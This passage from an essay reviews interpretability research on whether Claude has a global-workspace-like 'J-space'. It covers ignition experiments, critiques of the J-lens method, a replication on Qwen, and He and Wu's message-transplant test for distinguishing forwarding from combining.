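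In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, note that it predicts a hub made of a dedicated population of neurons with long-range connections. The J-space is instead made of directions spread over ordinary units that also carry other information. Dehaene and Naccache consider this difference important for neuroscience, but not for whether a machine could have a workspace.

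### Competition, modules and loops

In both Baars's theory and Shanahan's, contents compete for a limited workspace. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the usual sign of this competition is ignition, a sudden, all-or-none change in activity when something enters awareness. They wrote in their first draft that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition, and the final version of Gurnee and colleagues' study includes an experiment on this question.

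Gurnee and colleagues ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' token vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but it wasn't limited to the J-space. The rest of the activation also switched abruptly, only a little less sharply and a little later. The model seems to settle on one interpretation both inside and outside the J-space at about that depth.

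In another experiment, Claude had to hold two things in mind while copying an unrelated sentence. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. A concept and the answer to a sum appeared together much less often, at 9% of the relevant tokens compared with 29% by chance. The answer to the sum appeared prominently in 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the sum to do. There is therefore some competition, but one item does not exclude all others.

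Gurnee and colleagues concede that they haven't shown that the model has separate specialised modules or recurrent broadcasting, and they don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth may partly make up for the lack of recurrence, because successive layers can do what a recurrent network does in successive steps. The model also processes its own earlier output as it generates text.

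Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". They think the study strongly supports the weakest, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters the stream and what effects it then has. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules and sends all of them the same information. They see signs of a unified stream but aren't convinced there is one. If each representation became influential in its own way, the model would have many useful directions but wouldn't have a hub.

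### Whether the lens selects influential directions

A language model is built to produce words, so directions that promote words would naturally have large effects inside it. Butlin and colleagues raise a version of this objection. The J-lens selects directions that influence the output, so it may be no surprise that many components read from its vectors.

To see how the bias could arise, suppose the later layers triple one direction and leave a perpendicular one unchanged, and a word's output direction lies midway between the two. The J-lens vector for that word will contain three times as much of the tripled direction as of the other. The same would happen with a meaningless output direction, but none of the control sets was made by passing such directions back through the Jacobian. Rotating the J-lens vectors doesn't control for the bias, because it turns them away from the directions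 the later layers amplify. A better control would pass random output directions back through the same Jacobian and measure the gain of the resulting vectors.

The pattern across layers suggests that the way the lens selects its vectors does not fully explain their amplification. The lens uses the same method in early layers, but the next MLP block does not especially amplify the vectors there. If being close to an output word were enough, the gain should be highest in the final layers, but it falls there.

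The swaps are even harder to explain this way. Claude never says "spider" when answering the question about legs, and the swap changes the answer to match the new animal. Gurnee and colleagues also considered whether the "ant" direction might already partly encode "6". They found that swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model still had to look up the number.

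Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that such directions are to be expected and that this is part of what makes them interesting. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball before the text shows whether sport will come up. If many later computations might need that fact, using the same direction for all of them is efficient. Some of those computations end with the model outputting "basketball", so training would gradually move the shared direction towards the one for that word. On this account, the link with output words results from the shared format and isn't evidence against it.

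Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure of the finer claims about its structure, and cites the part of the study that includes the broadcast hub as an example. He thinks some of that evidence may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

### Tests in other models

Anthropic released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Nanda and two collaborators had already used an advance draft to test the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, building the lens from only 25 short passages. The results were mixed:

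- Swapping J-lens directions changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout.
- The middle layers divided into two or three overlapping bands, less cleanly than in Claude.
- Tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, while poetry and arithmetic failed.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better.

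The last result leaves open whether Qwen was using the intermediate step. "France" and "Paris" may lie in similar directions, so changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and says mistakes or a weaker model could explain the failures. The replication supports the basic idea of reportable intermediate concepts, but it did not include the MLP gain or the broadcast heads, so the evidence for those still comes from Claude.

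The same team found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readout when the model processed ambiguous sentences, such as puns and isolated lines of verse. This finding was not in the original study. Pushing the activations away from these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun, though removing the directions had little effect. If this holds up, some J-lens directions help direct a computation, and a hub could carry more than the names of things. The results are preliminary, and the team chose test prompts for which these tokens were prominent in the readout.

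*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) addresses a problem that affects any ablation of a broadcast channel. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the model is asked where the football is, the first module could send the holder's name, which the second combines with its own information to find the location. Or the first module could already have the location, and the second merely forwards it. Cutting the channel ruins the answer in both cases, so the ablation can't distinguish between them.

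He and Wu's test transplants a message from one situation into another. In the original situation, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the situation that supplies the message, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The model outputs "room" if the receiving module ignores the new message, "kitchen" if it forwards a ready-made answer, and "hospital" if it combines the name "Bill" with its own knowledge of the original situation. In a small language model that He and Wu built around a workspace, 97% of transplants produced the combined answer. Of two other models that differed only in their training data, one forwarded answers and the other combined information. Accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching could not distinguish those two models.

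By this standard, the swaps of J-lens directions are better evidence than the ablation of the broadcast heads. Replacing "France" with "China" produces "Beijing", which suggests that later parts of Claude combined the new country with stored information about it. The equivalent experiment for the heads would transplant their output from one prompt into another, using prompts for which forwarding and combining predict different answers. It might also detect a role that ablation hides. In one of He and Wu's designs, the workspace looked almost unnecessary when they switched it off, because the modules had a second route between them, but the transplant still showed that the model was using the workspace.
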